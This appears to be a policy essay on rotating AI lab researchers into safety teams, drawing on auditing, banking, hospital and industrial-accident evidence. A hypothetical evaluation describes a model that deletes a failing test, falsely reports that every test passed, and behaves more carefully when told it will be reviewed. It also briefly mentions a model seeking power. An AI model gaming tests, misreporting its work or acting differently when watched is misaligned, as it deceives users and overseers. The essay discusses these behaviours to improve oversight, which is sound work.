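### Whether auditors go easier on future colleagues

Messier and colleagues found that external auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's published accounts, charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a management training ground. In an accompanying experiment, external auditors saw internal auditors in such departments as less objective but no less competent.

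Distrust could explain the higher fees, since an external auditor who doubts the internal auditors' work has to do more of it herself. Companies that train managers this way may also be harder to audit for other reasons. Either way, these results concern reputation and do not show that the internal auditors were biased. Reputation still matters to a lab that wants outsiders to believe its test results, because an outside assessor might reasonably trust a result less if she learned that the person who produced it was about to rejoin the team that trained the model.

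Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management favoured an aggressive policy on when to count revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management.

Rose and colleagues also varied how much control the board had over those promotions, to see whether a stronger board would protect the auditors' objectivity. Stronger board control reduced it further. This weakens the case for letting a lab's head of safety review promotions, because giving an overseer power over someone's career may not make that person more candid. However, Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'*, questions whether the experiment captured how companies work.

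The clearest numbers come from Eller's experiment, in which 156 internal auditors read about Payton Landry, a fictional senior auditor who discovers that the chief financial officer has probably been inflating profits by recording expenses as long-term assets. In one version Landry is about to move into senior management, and in the other he plans to stay in audit. Participants estimated how likely Landry was to report the fraud to the head of audit.

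| Size of the fraud | Landry is staying in audit | Landry is moving into management |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of net income | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| 30% of net income | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both combined | 90.0% | 77.8% |

The overall gap of 12 percentage points is fairly large, at about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Participants in every group rated Landry's responsibility to report the fraud at 6.9 or more out of 7, so uncertainty about his duty does not explain the gap. A lab probably couldn't solve the problem by reminding visiting researchers of their obligations, since they would already know them.

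Participants predicted what someone else would do, a common method for avoiding self-flattering answers. Their predictions may therefore show what auditors think of ambitious colleagues better than how those colleagues behave. Only 5.5% of the people Eller emailed took part. The case is more relevant to a safety posting because Landry was due to leave within a few months, as a researcher on a six-month posting always is.

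*An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) used a task closer to a safety tester's work, because participants judged risks instead of deciding whether to report a fraud. The participants, 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry, considered a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. Reporting to management instead of the committee made no significant difference to their risk ratings if the audit department was not a training ground, but if it was, those who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management wanted.

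At OpenAI, where safety teams report to a research leader, a visiting researcher would be in much the same position as that last group. But a separate reporting line did not fully solve the problem in the experiment. Auditors in a training-ground department recommended the investment more favourably. To the researchers' surprise, auditors overall were also more favourable when they reported to the committee than to management.

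Not every experiment found a bias. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, asked experienced auditors, invited from the United States and India, to assess the risk of fraud and of weak controls. Temporary and career auditors gave similar answers, whether they reported to the chief financial officer or to the head of the audit committee. Chacko's study is a dissertation, and studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal, so the published experiments may overstate the bias.

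All these experiments used imaginary cases in which nobody's career was at stake. Pressure from a real manager might have a stronger effect, although a real auditor would also worry that someone might discover what she had left out. A lab should expect some bias from people who are about to return, but it can't estimate how much from these experiments.

### What happened at companies that rotate auditors

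In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about the effects of rotation, then tested what they had heard against data from real companies. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had lower financial reporting quality, which is roughly how far readers can rely on the accounts. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it could still be small.

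The data cannot prove that rotation made the accounts worse. Companies choose how to staff their audit departments, and one growing too fast to find enough managers might rotate its auditors and also keep poor accounts. Even if rotation was the cause, the auditors may have missed problems because they were inexperienced, without favouring anyone. A lab would need to know whether it was dealing with inexperience or favouritism, because closer supervision helps a researcher on rotation who doesn't recognise a serious fault, but it may not help with one who recognises the fault and decides to call it minor.

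Christ and colleagues found that the link between rotation and poor reporting was weaker where the audit department had consistent leadership or supervision, where the audit committee monitored closely, and where management gave the auditors oversight and direction. At a lab, a long-serving head of testing who has seen 50 reports of models misreporting their own work is likely to notice when a visiting researcher rates her old team's case much lower than the others.

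Some companies rotate even the head of audit. *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (FM magazine, 2013) lists five safeguards that Chambers proposed for these companies. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head of audit, and should look especially closely at how she audits the area she came from. If possible, she should report to someone outside that area. The terms of the rotation should discourage her from returning to it, and she should stay in the job for at least five years.

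A six-month safety posting with a guaranteed return to the same team completely breaks the last two of these rules. The rules rest more on professional judgement than on experiments, and a junior researcher needs less protection from conflicts than a head of department does. They are still a reason not to let anyone lead a safety team on a short rotation. The institute also requires ordinary audit staff to wait at least a year before auditing activities they used to perform. Under that rule, a researcher on a six-month posting would return to her old team six months before she could test its work.

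### Why managers may listen to a visitor

Independence is of limited use if nobody acts on a tester's findings, and managers may be more likely to act on findings from temporary staff. *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 355 heads of internal audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors passing through on the way to management than from other auditors. Two experiments supported this view, one with 147 executives who had about 25 years of experience on average and the other with 47 people recruited online. The main reason was that managers thought the temporary auditors had more natural ability.

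A later study supports the same conclusion. *Are internal audits associated with reductions in perceived risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) found that managers whose units had been audited reported a greater fall in risk than other managers did. The fall was greater at companies that used audit as a training ground. But these were the managers' own ratings, and a manager may well feel safer after a friendly audit that missed something.

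The same doubt applies to recommendations. Managers might rely on temporary auditors because these auditors give better advice, or because they are impressed by clever people whose advice is easy to accept. Carcello and colleagues measured whether managers would follow the advice, which is little evidence of whether they should. Even so, a lab gains nothing from a warning that its managers dismiss because they think the person giving it doesn't understand how models work.

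Some evidence suggests that engineers treat safety staff this way. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people who work on or teach about complex systems. One systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share every detail with a safety team they did not consider "technical enough". Another participant said a designer was usually left out of conversations about hazards because he did not have "AI" in his title.

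Two remarks from eight interviews can't show how common this problem is, but it would be serious at a lab. A tester can't check the effects of a training shortcut that nobody has told her about. A researcher who used the same shortcut last year would know to ask about it, and her former colleagues would find it hard to evade her questions.

#### Weighing credibility against independence

A fault gets fixed only if a tester discovers it, reports it and persuades someone to act. Suppose a permanent tester discovers half the faults in a model, reports 90% of them, and gets managers to act on half her reports. About 22 of every 100 faults are then fixed. If a visitor reports only 78% of the faults she discovers, but discovers 60% of all faults and gets action on 60% of her reports, about 28 are fixed. The two reporting rates come from Eller's experiment, and the other figures are invented. With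 those reporting rates, the product of the visitor's discovery and persuasion rates would have to be about 16% higher than the permanent tester's to make up for her lower reporting rate.

That seems achievable for a capable researcher, so a lab that looked only at totals might conclude that visitors were worth having. But the visitor is most likely to hold back the findings that would take up the most of her old team's time, and those may include the ones that matter most. In Eller's experiment, the gap was 15 points for the large fraud and 9 for the small one. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the difference between those two figures may be due to chance, but there is no sign that participants expected Landry to make an exception for something serious.

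*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found that internal audit had to be both competent and independent to monitor a company's financial reporting effectively. A fault can stay in place because an expert has a reason to keep quiet about it or because an outsider doesn't know what to look for.

Inside knowledge and independence can come from different people. A researcher on rotation could explain how her old team trained the model and suggest where to look for problems, while a permanent safety researcher decided what to report. Both would need access to the raw results, or the permanent researcher would learn only what the rotating one chose to mention.

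### NASA's permanent safety staff

Long service doesn't guarantee independence either. In one experiment that Eller describes, internal auditors whose pay depended on the share price were less likely to report an accounting violation. Owning shares had no such effect. Permanent safety staff at a lab may have a similar conflict of interest if their bonuses depend on a successful launch.

NASA had permanent safety offices when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, over 22 years, shuttle managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The investigators found that safety staff, whom they had expected to be deeply involved in decisions about the flight,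 had largely kept silent and had often accepted serious risks without good evidence.

NASA had received repeated warnings about this weakness. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission told the agency to create a safety office independent of its flight programmes. NASA set up an office at headquarters within months, but gave its head no direct authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes whose safety they were meant to oversee. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. A 1999 review also concluded that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

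By 2003 NASA had also cut many safety jobs, and a career in safety had lost prestige. The shuttle programme decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed. A lab would make the same mistake if the executive in charge of training its next model also set the testing team's budget. Even a tester who planned to stay for 20 years would then have a reason to avoid annoying that executive.

#### How the US Navy did it

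The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with two Navy programmes, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's submarines and some of its ships. SUBSAFE, which aims to stop submarines from flooding, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963.

Both programmes keep decisions about safety requirements away from managers who have to deliver a vessel on time and within budget. Under SUBSAFE, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that sets the requirements and the one that checks compliance. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress that his own office, which was in charge of ship design and engineering, was the first of these (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The Navy therefore had both technical knowledge and independence, because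 the people with authority over safety were engineers who were not responsible for the schedule.

Naval Reactors also emphasizes continuity. Its director serves for at least eight years, and staff record the reason for every technical requirement, so a newcomer who thinks a rule is pointless can find out what it is for. Leaders ask for dissenting opinions and are expected to examine the question critically themselves if nobody offers one.

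The programme does use rotation, but not the kind a lab would use for its capabilities researchers. Key headquarters staff regularly take field posts to stay familiar with operations, maintenance and training, while their careers remain within the programme. A lab could similarly send permanent safety staff to work with capabilities teams for a few months. They would return knowing more about how the teams train models, which might answer the complaint that they aren't technical enough, and the head of safety would still decide their next promotion. However, some might adopt the capabilities team's views or ask to stay.

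By 2003 the nuclear Navy had run its reactors for a combined 5,500 years or more without a reactor accident. But the investigators picked these programmes because they had done well, and other organisations may have had long-serving directors and separate safety authorities and still failed. Naval engineers could also write down in detail what a safe submarine must do. AI researchers can't yet do that for a highly capable model, and an independent authority can't do much to enforce requirements that nobody knows how to write.

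Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, gave Congress a practical reason for separate authority. According to SpaceNews, he warned that pressure over cost and schedules would return within 12 to 18 months, and that NASA should not then depend on senior managers to step in. The same concern could apply to OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2026, which it made while regulators and the press were watching closely.

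### What visitors can do, and what they should leave to others

Schuett divides the work of managing risk into three "lines", following a model that many listed companies use. The first line makes the product and is ultimately responsible for its risks. The second line offers the first line expert help and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At a lab, capabilities teams belong to the first line and most safety teams to the second. Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI developer had set up the third.

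A safety rotation moves people from the first line to the second, where knowing the builders well is partly an advantage. The studies of rotating auditors concern the third line, where such familiarity is mostly a disadvantage, so they probably overstate the danger of letting a capabilities researcher help design a test. They apply much more directly if she tells the board that the test was good enough.

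Internal auditors should not be temporary staff, because in each of the jobs Schuett proposes for them, the useful finding is one that somebody senior would prefer not to hear. Auditors would examine how a lab decides which dangerous abilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire outside hackers to probe the lab's security, and use interviews and documents to check whether staff follow its safety framework.

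Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer believes that a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and her research lead has threatened to fire her if she says so. She could tell an auditor who does not answer to the lead. But if the auditor were on a six-month posting, he or she might be working for that lead once it ended.

Auditors would face other pressures. Schuett accepts that senior management can capture an internal audit department, that audits would sometimes delay a release, and that much depends on the ability of the individual auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett recommends that labs train some professional auditors in AI and some AI experts in auditing. A capabilities researcher who moved permanently would be a strong candidate for training in auditing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025)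 warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that technical staff who become auditors could be checking controls they recently helped to design, unless the lab makes them wait before auditing.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes who can approve a release. Auditing a model takes scarce technical skill, while auditing governance mainly involves interviews and reading documents. A visiting researcher's knowledge is therefore most useful for auditing models and least useful for auditing governance, where she would be examining the decisions of people who will soon be her bosses again. For technical help with an audit, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Those specialists have no team at the lab to return to, though the lab has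 to decide how much secret information to show them.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a team trained its model | Visitor | She knows the methods, and others can check her account against the records |
| Building a test, or reproducing a reported failure | Visitor | A colleague can run it again |
| Reading records of her old team's model | Visitor and a permanent colleague | She may spot what others miss, but she may also excuse it |
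| Choosing which tests to run before a launch | Permanent core | Nobody may notice a test that is missing from the list |
| Rating how serious a finding is | Permanent core, after hearing the visitor | The evidence is often ambiguous, which leaves room for bias |
| Recommending for or against a release | Permanent core | The visitor's old team has a direct interest in the answer |
| Checking the safety team's work for the board, or hearing from whistleblowers | Internal audit | Both require independence from the research leaders |

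A good rule for borderline cases is to give a visitor work in which colleagues could tell if she went easy on her old team. If she builds a weak test, a colleague can expose the weakness by running it on an older model that is known to misbehave and seeing that the model passes. Colleagues may have nothing similar to check if she persuades a meeting that a strange result is probably noise.

A lab needs enough permanent testers to rate findings and choose tests themselves. If it has 20 visitors and only five permanent testers, who also supervise the visitors, it will come under pressure before a launch to let visitors do this work. The visitors may do it competently, but the lab would have no easy way of knowing whether they had been too lenient.

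## Whether expected handovers expose problems or create them

A visiting researcher who is tempted to go easy on her old team knows that somebody else will soon take over her tests. If she hides a bad result and her successor finds it, she will look careless or dishonest. Reporting it herself may be unpleasant, but it could easily be safer for her. Rotation can have this benefit even if it doesn't make her care more about safety.

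The same pressure could apply in her usual job. When she leaves for six months, a colleague has to take over her training runs, and he may notice a shortcut she never mentioned. Each posting therefore creates handovers in both jobs, and either handover can expose a problem or cause it to be overlooked.

### Business loans in Argentina

The best evidence that people disclose problems before a handover comes from banking. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied loan officers at a bank that regularly moved borrowers between officers. Officers who expected to lose a borrower reported on it more accurately and included more bad news.

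A 2008 version of the paper by Hertzberg and colleagues uses data on 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies from the Argentine business of a large multinational bank. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated the risk every month that it would not repay. These tasks conflicted because a bad rating suggested that the officer's own lending advice had been poor.

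The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years. Managers did not always follow it, but once an officer had handled a company for about 33 months, there was a 58% chance that the bank would reassign the company within the next three months.

Hertzberg and colleagues could isolate the effect of expecting a handover because its timing depended on when the officer had taken the company on, not on how the company was doing. They compared the officer's ratings with those other banks gave the same company in the same month. If the company had run into trouble, the other banks should have noticed too. They also checked a second rating, which a computer calculated from financial records and the officer could not adjust, and found no particular pattern in it as the three-year limit approached.

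The officers' own ratings predicted default better in some years than in others. On the bank's scale, 1 meant the lowest risk and 2 meant somewhat more. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, the companies she rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than those she rated 1. The difference had vanished by the end of the second year, but by the end of the third, with a handover likely, it was 28 points.

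Ratings also became more pessimistic in that third year, by about 12% of a standard deviation, after drifting towards optimism for two years. The pattern was the same for officers who ended up keeping their companies beyond the limit. Since these officers never had a successor, this is good evidence that expecting one changed the reports.

#### Why officers owned up

Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which a loan officer has two reputations, one for lending to sound companies and one for noticing trouble. Reporting that a company may not repay harms the first and helps the second. If she cares more about the first, she keeps quiet and hopes the company recovers. Once she expects a successor, silence becomes riskier, because the bank may learn both that she made a bad loan and that she failed to spot it.

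The officers' careers fit this account. An officer who downgraded a company in her third year managing it later managed about 15% fewer companies. If her successor downgraded it instead, the damage to her career was two to five times as large (the paper gives different ranges in different places). The successor's own career did not suffer, so he had no reason to protect her.

As a rough rule, a purely selfish officer should report a problem when *s* is less than *p* × *e*, where *s* is the harm to her from reporting it herself, *e* is the harm to her if her successor exposes it, and *p* is the chance that he does. If exposure would hurt her four times as much as reporting, she should report any problem that her successor has more than a 25% chance of exposing. If it would hurt her only twice as much, the threshold rises to 50%.

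A lab could encourage disclosure by punishing concealment more severely, but reducing *s* would probably work better. A researcher who loses nothing by reporting a fault in her own work should report it even if her successor is unlikely to find it.

This evidence comes from one bank, whose officers had unusually good reason to care what a successor found. All but one stayed until the end of the seven-year sample, so their reputations stayed with them. A capabilities researcher can move to a rival lab, and even if she stays, she returns to a manager who may never hear what her successor found. The oldest quarter of the officers also didn't change their ratings as a handover approached, probably because their reputations were already secure. A lab's most eminent researchers might not respond to an approaching handover either.

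The study doesn't show how often people should rotate. Officers who expect to leave after six months have less reason to get to know a company, and they take what they learn with them, even if the approaching handover keeps them honest.

### Crop loans in India

A bank in India had a similar three-year rule and got a much worse result. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) examined more than 43,000 crop loans that 44 branch managers made to small farmers. Farmers repaid each loan in a single payment after a year, so a manager who expected to leave after three years knew that most loans she made in her last year would come due under her successor.

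Loans made in the last six months of a manager's expected time at a branch were 10 percentage points more likely to default than earlier loans. The gap was 18 points for loans made in the last three months and 22 points for those made in the last month.

The farmers had no accounts or tax returns, and many had little education. To judge whether one of them would repay, a manager had to find out whether he was honest, whether relatives would help him after a bad harvest, and whether he planned to spend the money on his farm or on a family ceremony. She had no reliable way to show later that she had checked. If the loan failed, the bank could not tell whether she had chosen the borrower carelessly or her successor had neglected him. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that neither manager had much reason to try hard.

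Other explanations are possible. For example, farmers may have felt less obliged to repay a manager they hardly knew. To test this, Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans that a manager should have expected to hand over but kept because her transfer came late. These were about 15 percentage points more likely to default than loans she had never expected to hand over. The same manager handled them throughout, so a change of manager can't have been the cause. Her carelessness before the expected transfer is a plausible cause.

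Yet these managers behaved much like the Argentine officers when a successor could check their work. The one fact a successor could look up was whether a borrower had defaulted before, which the bank kept on record. Managers nearing the end of their time at a branch became less likely to lend to previous defaulters, even as they did less of the work that left no record.

The two banks differed in other ways, so the kind of information may not explain the whole contrast. Promotion at the Indian bank depended mainly on years of service, which gave managers less to lose from a bad loan. Borrowers there also defaulted often, missing the due date on 63% of the loans, partly because local politicians discouraged the bank from seizing farmers' land. An AI lab shouldn't expect effects of the same size, but it should take the direction seriously, since Bhowal and colleagues suspect that rotation is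 poorly suited to innovative companies, where much of the work is hard to verify.

### The same problem in a safety test

Both kinds of information turn up in a single safety evaluation. Suppose a visiting researcher has three weeks left on her posting and is testing whether a new model cheats on programming tasks. She runs the model 400 times, and in 12 of those runs it deletes a test that its program has failed and tells the user that every test passed.

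Her old team trained this model, so she would like the cheating rate to be lower. She could call eight of the 12 cases ambiguous and report a rate of 1% instead of 3%. But the lab keeps all 400 records and the script that scored them, her successor can read the 12 cases in an afternoon, and her name is on the report. In the rule above, *p* is therefore high, so even a researcher with no interest in safety should report all 12 and explain which ones she finds doubtful.

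She also suspects, from reading the records, that the model was more careful whenever the task mentioned that somebody would review its work. If its behavior depends on signs that people are watching, the true rate of cheating could be well above 3%. Checking would take about two weeks, and she hasn't written the idea down.

If she says nothing, her successor will probably never know she had the thought. If the model is caught cheating customers four months later, her manager won't be able to tell whether she missed the warning signs, her successor missed them, or later training changed the model. Here *p* is close to zero, so a harsher penalty for concealment would make almost no difference. She has a strong incentive to spend her last two weeks on something she can finish.

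The lab can change this by asking her to write the suspicion down when she first has it. In a useful note, she would identify the records that worried her, estimate how likely the problem is, and describe a test that would settle it. Her successor could then run the same 400 tasks without mentioning review and compare the results. If the cheating rate rises from 3% to 9%, the suspicion was right.

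A lab can save the exact version of the model a researcher tested, while a bank manager can't go back and interview a farmer as he was last spring. The researcher's successor can therefore investigate her doubts months later, but only if he knows about them, so the lab still depends on her willingness to write them down.

### When a hospital doctor's rotation ends

The effects discussed so far come mostly from people expecting a handover. The handover itself can also do harm, because the newcomer doesn't know what her predecessor knew. Hospitals are a good place to measure this harm, since resident doctors change departments every few weeks and hospitals count deaths carefully.

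Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, examined 230,701 discharges from ten US veterans' hospitals. They compared patients who were in hospital when their doctor's rotation ended, and who died or went home within the following week, with all other patients. Interns are doctors in their first year of training, and residents here are more senior trainees. Denson and colleagues reported these results.

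| Who rotated off | Deaths in hospital after a handover | Deaths among other patients | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern only | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Resident only | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.16) |
| Both | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.33) |

Most of the difference in death rates has nothing to do with handovers. In the intern group, the raw percentages imply odds of death about 78% higher. After Denson and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, length of stay and similar factors, the odds were 12% higher, which would still mean roughly two extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

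Even this estimate may be too high. Patients who spend three weeks in hospital are much more likely to be there on the day the doctors change than patients who spend two nights, and they are usually sicker. Statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that difference.

Denson and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison, between patients admitted in the two days before a changeover and patients admitted on the same days of the week two weeks later. This removed the most obvious reason to distrust the main result. Deaths no longer differed significantly, though this smaller comparison could have missed a modest effect.

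*Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023), a later study, was designed to avoid the problem. It followed 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals where residents usually changed on the first Monday of the month. It classified each patient by whether their first Monday in hospital was a changeover day, so a long stay did not make a patient more likely to be in the changeover group.

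About 2.4% of the changeover patients died within a week, compared with 2.5% of the others. Changeover patients stayed 0.2 days longer on average, and doctors sent slightly fewer people home on changeover day. A doctor who has just met a patient may reasonably want another day before discharging him. Manzoor and colleagues estimate that the delays used 327 to 504 extra bed-days a year across the four hospitals.

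For the last six years of the study, the results were compatible with anything from a 13% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of death. A small effect therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least in hospitals like these, where nurses stay on the ward and a senior doctor supervises the team.

#### The yearly changeover

A much bigger change happens each July in the United States, when new doctors start work and existing trainees move up a grade. *July Effect*, a 2011 review by Young, Ranji and colleagues, covered 39 studies of this changeover. Only six of the 27 studies that measured deaths found an increase, but those six included five of the 11 better-designed studies and just one of the 16 weaker ones. In the five better studies, the increase ranged from about 4% to 34%, depending partly on how they measured it.

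Young and colleagues concluded that deaths rise, but they were cautious about how much. Sixteen of the 39 studies did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and few adjusted for the time of year, which affects death rates even in hospitals without trainees. Later research has mostly contradicted their conclusion. By the end of 2019 there were 113 studies, of which 92 found no July effect. The pooled odds of death were only 1% higher, with a range from 2% lower to 5% higher.

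Some groups of patients may still be at risk. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes*, a study of French intensive care units, found that deaths did not rise overall in the first month after residents rotated, but did rise among less severely ill patients. Results for one subgroup are often due to chance. If this one is real, a likely explanation is that experienced doctors watch the sickest patients closely even when the residents are new. The equivalent at a lab would be a routine test that no senior person checks.

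In one study in the review, fifth-year trainees who were new to a hospital had as many undesirable events as interns did, so not knowing the workplace may matter as much as inexperience. A capabilities researcher who joins the testing team at her own lab knows her workplace better than those trainees did, but she probably won't know which tests have misled her new colleagues before, and that knowledge can easily be lost in a handover.

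The medical evidence is mildly reassuring about handovers that people do often, with good records and permanent staff around them. It is less informative about a lab that has just started rotating people. A sick patient also keeps showing symptoms that the next doctor can notice, but if a doubt about a model is forgotten in a handover, there may be no sign of a problem until after the model's release.

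### Known hazards at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The accident shows how an organisation can record a hazard, or even experience it several times, without anyone taking responsibility for it.

Workers had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. The liquid normally stood at about 6.5 feet, but that day it reached 158 feet without the operators knowing. The Oil & Gas Journal article *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* explains that the level instrument was wrongly calibrated because its setting came from a data sheet that had probably not been updated since 1975. The refinery also knew of eight earlier releases from the same unit and had investigated only three.

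Many people must have taken over responsibility for that instrument in 30 years, and each could assume the sheet was right because it had been there when they arrived. An uninvestigated release is just as easy to inherit. A new manager who learns that it happened two years ago, and that the plant has run normally since, may well decide that her predecessor dealt with it.

These facts don't show how much the changes of manager contributed to the explosion. One manager who stayed for 20 years could have neglected the same instrument. According to ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, BP's internal report blamed a senior executive for a "muddled" organisation and found that the refinery had not been properly maintained for some years before 2002. But where responsibility is already unclear, every handover gives people another chance to assume that a hazard is somebody else's job.

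Texas City also shows a limit to the argument from the Argentine bank. Disclosure helps only if someone has to act on it. If a visiting researcher reports that a model may behave differently under review, and nobody is responsible for following up, her successor will know about the hazard but the model will be no safer.

### Records and overlap

A lab that wants outgoing researchers to be honest should make their work easy to check. For every test, including failed and abandoned ones, it should keep the full records, the scoring script and the exact version of the model. Researchers should not be able to alter any of these after reporting the result. Otherwise a successor who finds something odd can't tell whether it was there originally.

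Researchers should keep a separate list of their doubts and add to it every week. If they write it only in the last few days of a posting, they will forget some doubts and leave out others that now look awkward. The lab should also accept that most entries will turn out to be false alarms, because researchers whose managers tease them about these will stop writing their doubts down.

Every unresolved problem should belong to a named member of the permanent staff, even while a visitor is working on it, so that someone is still responsible for it after the visitor leaves. That staff member decides whether to investigate, fix or accept the problem, and records the reason. In a digest published for the 20th anniversary of Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends something similar on a larger scale, with systems for sharing the lessons of past incidents across the whole organisation.

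The successor should rerun a sample of the outgoing researcher's tests without telling her in advance which ones. Hertzberg and colleagues point out that even a random chance of rotation could keep people honest at lower cost. A lab could go further and have a second tester recheck a random tenth of everyone's work each month. This would provide much of the disclosure benefit without moving anyone to a new job, so disclosure alone is a weak reason to introduce rotations.

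New arrivals also need a period in which they can report inherited problems without blame. Loan officers at the Argentine bank suffered no harm from downgrading a company in their first six months. On a six-month posting, this period should last about a month. After that, new arrivals would share responsibility for any problem they could have found in the records, which gives them a reason to read the records promptly.

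#### How long to overlap

Two weeks of overlap seems reasonable for a six-month posting, though no study has tested the length. In the first week, the two researchers could go through the open problems together. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *The July Effect* similarly recommends that hospitals require outgoing doctors to discuss their most difficult patients with the newcomers. In the second week, the newcomer could run the tests herself while her predecessor is still there to answer questions.

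Overlapping the postings would take a modest amount of staff time. A lab with 20 visitors on six-month postings has 40 handovers a year, so two weeks of overlap for each would take 80 weeks of work, or about one and a half full-time researchers. Even in medicine, it is uncertain whether overlap would prevent any harm. *End of Resident Rotation May Be Risky Time For Hospitalized Patients*, an interview about the Denson study, describes the "warm handoff" that some teaching hospitals had introduced as unlikely to do harm, but says its effect on patients still needed study.

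A long overlap could also weaken the pressure to disclose. Two people who have worked side by side for a month may become friends, and the newcomer may hesitate to report that her predecessor miscounted. So she should do her random checks after the predecessor has left and send the results to a permanent member of staff.

Replacing a few people at a time is another sensible precaution. Young and colleagues suggest staggered starts for trainee doctors, so that a hospital never loses much of its experience at once. The Toronto hospitals tried a version of this in 2013, when they moved senior doctors' changeovers to a different day from the residents'. The change made no significant difference to deaths or length of stay, but it cost very little. A lab could replace its 20 visitors two or three at a time and avoid handovers in the few weeks before a launch.

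A researcher who finishes a posting still works at the lab, unlike most people who leave a job. Her successor can ask her what a cryptic note means, and her old manager should expect her to spend about an hour a week answering such questions for the first month. The lab should also tell her what the checks on her work found. If nobody ever does, she and her colleagues will learn not to worry about what a successor might find.

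## How a lab could design and test a rotation

The earlier examples used a lab with 200 capabilities researchers. Testing whether a rotation works takes more people, so suppose a lab has 600, in 60 teams of ten. The rules below are a reasonable first attempt for such a lab, but nobody has tried them together, and several have little evidence behind them.

| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes | Everyone who trains models or designs their training, with team managers early in the order | Volunteers may need it least, and a manager decides what happens to a returning researcher's warnings |
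| Length | Six months, full time, once every five years | A visitor probably needs one to three months to become useful |
| Choice of post | She ranks the open posts and usually gets one of her first two | People who ask for one thing and get another lose motivation |
| Tasks | Work the safety team already wants done | If nobody needs the result, the posting is an exercise |
| Supervision | One permanent mentor, at half time, for at most four visitors | She can't yet tell when a reassuring result is wrong |
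| Authority | She may pause a run or test she is working on, and permanent staff decide when it restarts | A finding that only goes into a report may change nothing |
| Her own team's model | She explains how the team trained it, but does not rate its faults or advise on its release | She will soon work for the people she would be judging |
| Overlap | Two weeks with her successor, plus a list of doubts that she updates weekly | Some doubts leave no trace in the records |
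| Career credit | The promotion panel judges her output on the months she was in her old job, and her mentor explains what her safety work changed | Otherwise the posting could cost her a promotion |
| After return | For a year, she joins a monthly review of strange model behaviour and a quarterly emergency drill | Skills and habits fade if her old job never calls for them |
| Postponement | Once, for three months at most, on a list that all staff can read | There is always another launch |

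The rule about tasks would probably be the hardest to keep. With 120 postings a year, the lab needs 120 tasks that a newcomer can do and an expert can check quickly. If the safety teams can list only 70, the lab should send 70 people and let the others wait, because a researcher who spends six months on a made-up task will tell her colleagues about it.

The lab should also protect visitors who use their power to pause training runs. Suppose a visitor stops a run overnight because of what turns out to be a false alarm. If her mentor then has to spend a week defending her, the next visitor will be less willing to stop one. The lab should decide in advance how much computing time it will accept losing to false alarms, and should not charge that time to the team whose run was stopped.

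### What it would cost

All the figures in this example are assumptions. Each of the 600 researchers does six months of safety work every five years, so 120 start a posting each year and 60 are away at any time. Each researcher spends the first two months of a posting learning, then does as much work as a permanent colleague for the remaining four. A person-year is one person working full time for a year.

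| Step | Calculation | Person-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time away from capabilities research | 120 postings × 6 months | 60 |
| Time spent learning | 120 postings × 2 months | 20 |
| Useful safety work | 120 postings × 4 months | 40 |
| Mentors' time | 60 visitors ÷ 4 per mentor × half time | 7.5 |
| Net gain in safety work | 40 − 7.5 | 32.5 |

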